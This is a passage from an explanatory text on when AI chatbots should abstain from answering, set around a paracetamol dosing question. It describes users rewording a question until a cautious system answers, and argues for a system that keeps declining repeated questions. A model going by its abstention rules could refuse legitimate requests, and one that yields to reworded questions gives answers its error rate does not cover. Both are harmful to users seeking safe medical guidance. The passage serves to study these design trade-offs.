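Switching can also make a cautious system look safer than it is for the people who use it. Suppose a chatbot declines 40 of 100 questions and answers 3 of the rest wrongly. If users take 20 of the declined questions to a chatbot that answers everything and gets half of them wrong, they receive another 10 wrong answers, but the first chatbot's operator records only the original 3. For users who switch, the earlier rule for deciding when to abstain should therefore use the other chatbot's accuracy,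 not a pharmacist's.

Rewording a question gives the user another chance to get past the threshold. If each new version has a 20% chance of producing an answer, someone who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting one. The operator's measured error rate may not apply to that answer, because the calibration set probably contained questions asked once, not reworded until the system answered.

A system should recognise a repeated question and continue to abstain unless the user has added relevant information, such as the time the first paracetamol tablet was taken. A demand like "just give me a number" is not a good reason to reconsider.

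The wording of an abstention can make the safer choices easier. For the second tablet, the message could give the cautious default described earlier and offer to connect the user to a pharmacist. It should also make clear that declining to answer doesn't mean the tablet is safe or dangerous, since even the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment may have misread a deferral that way.
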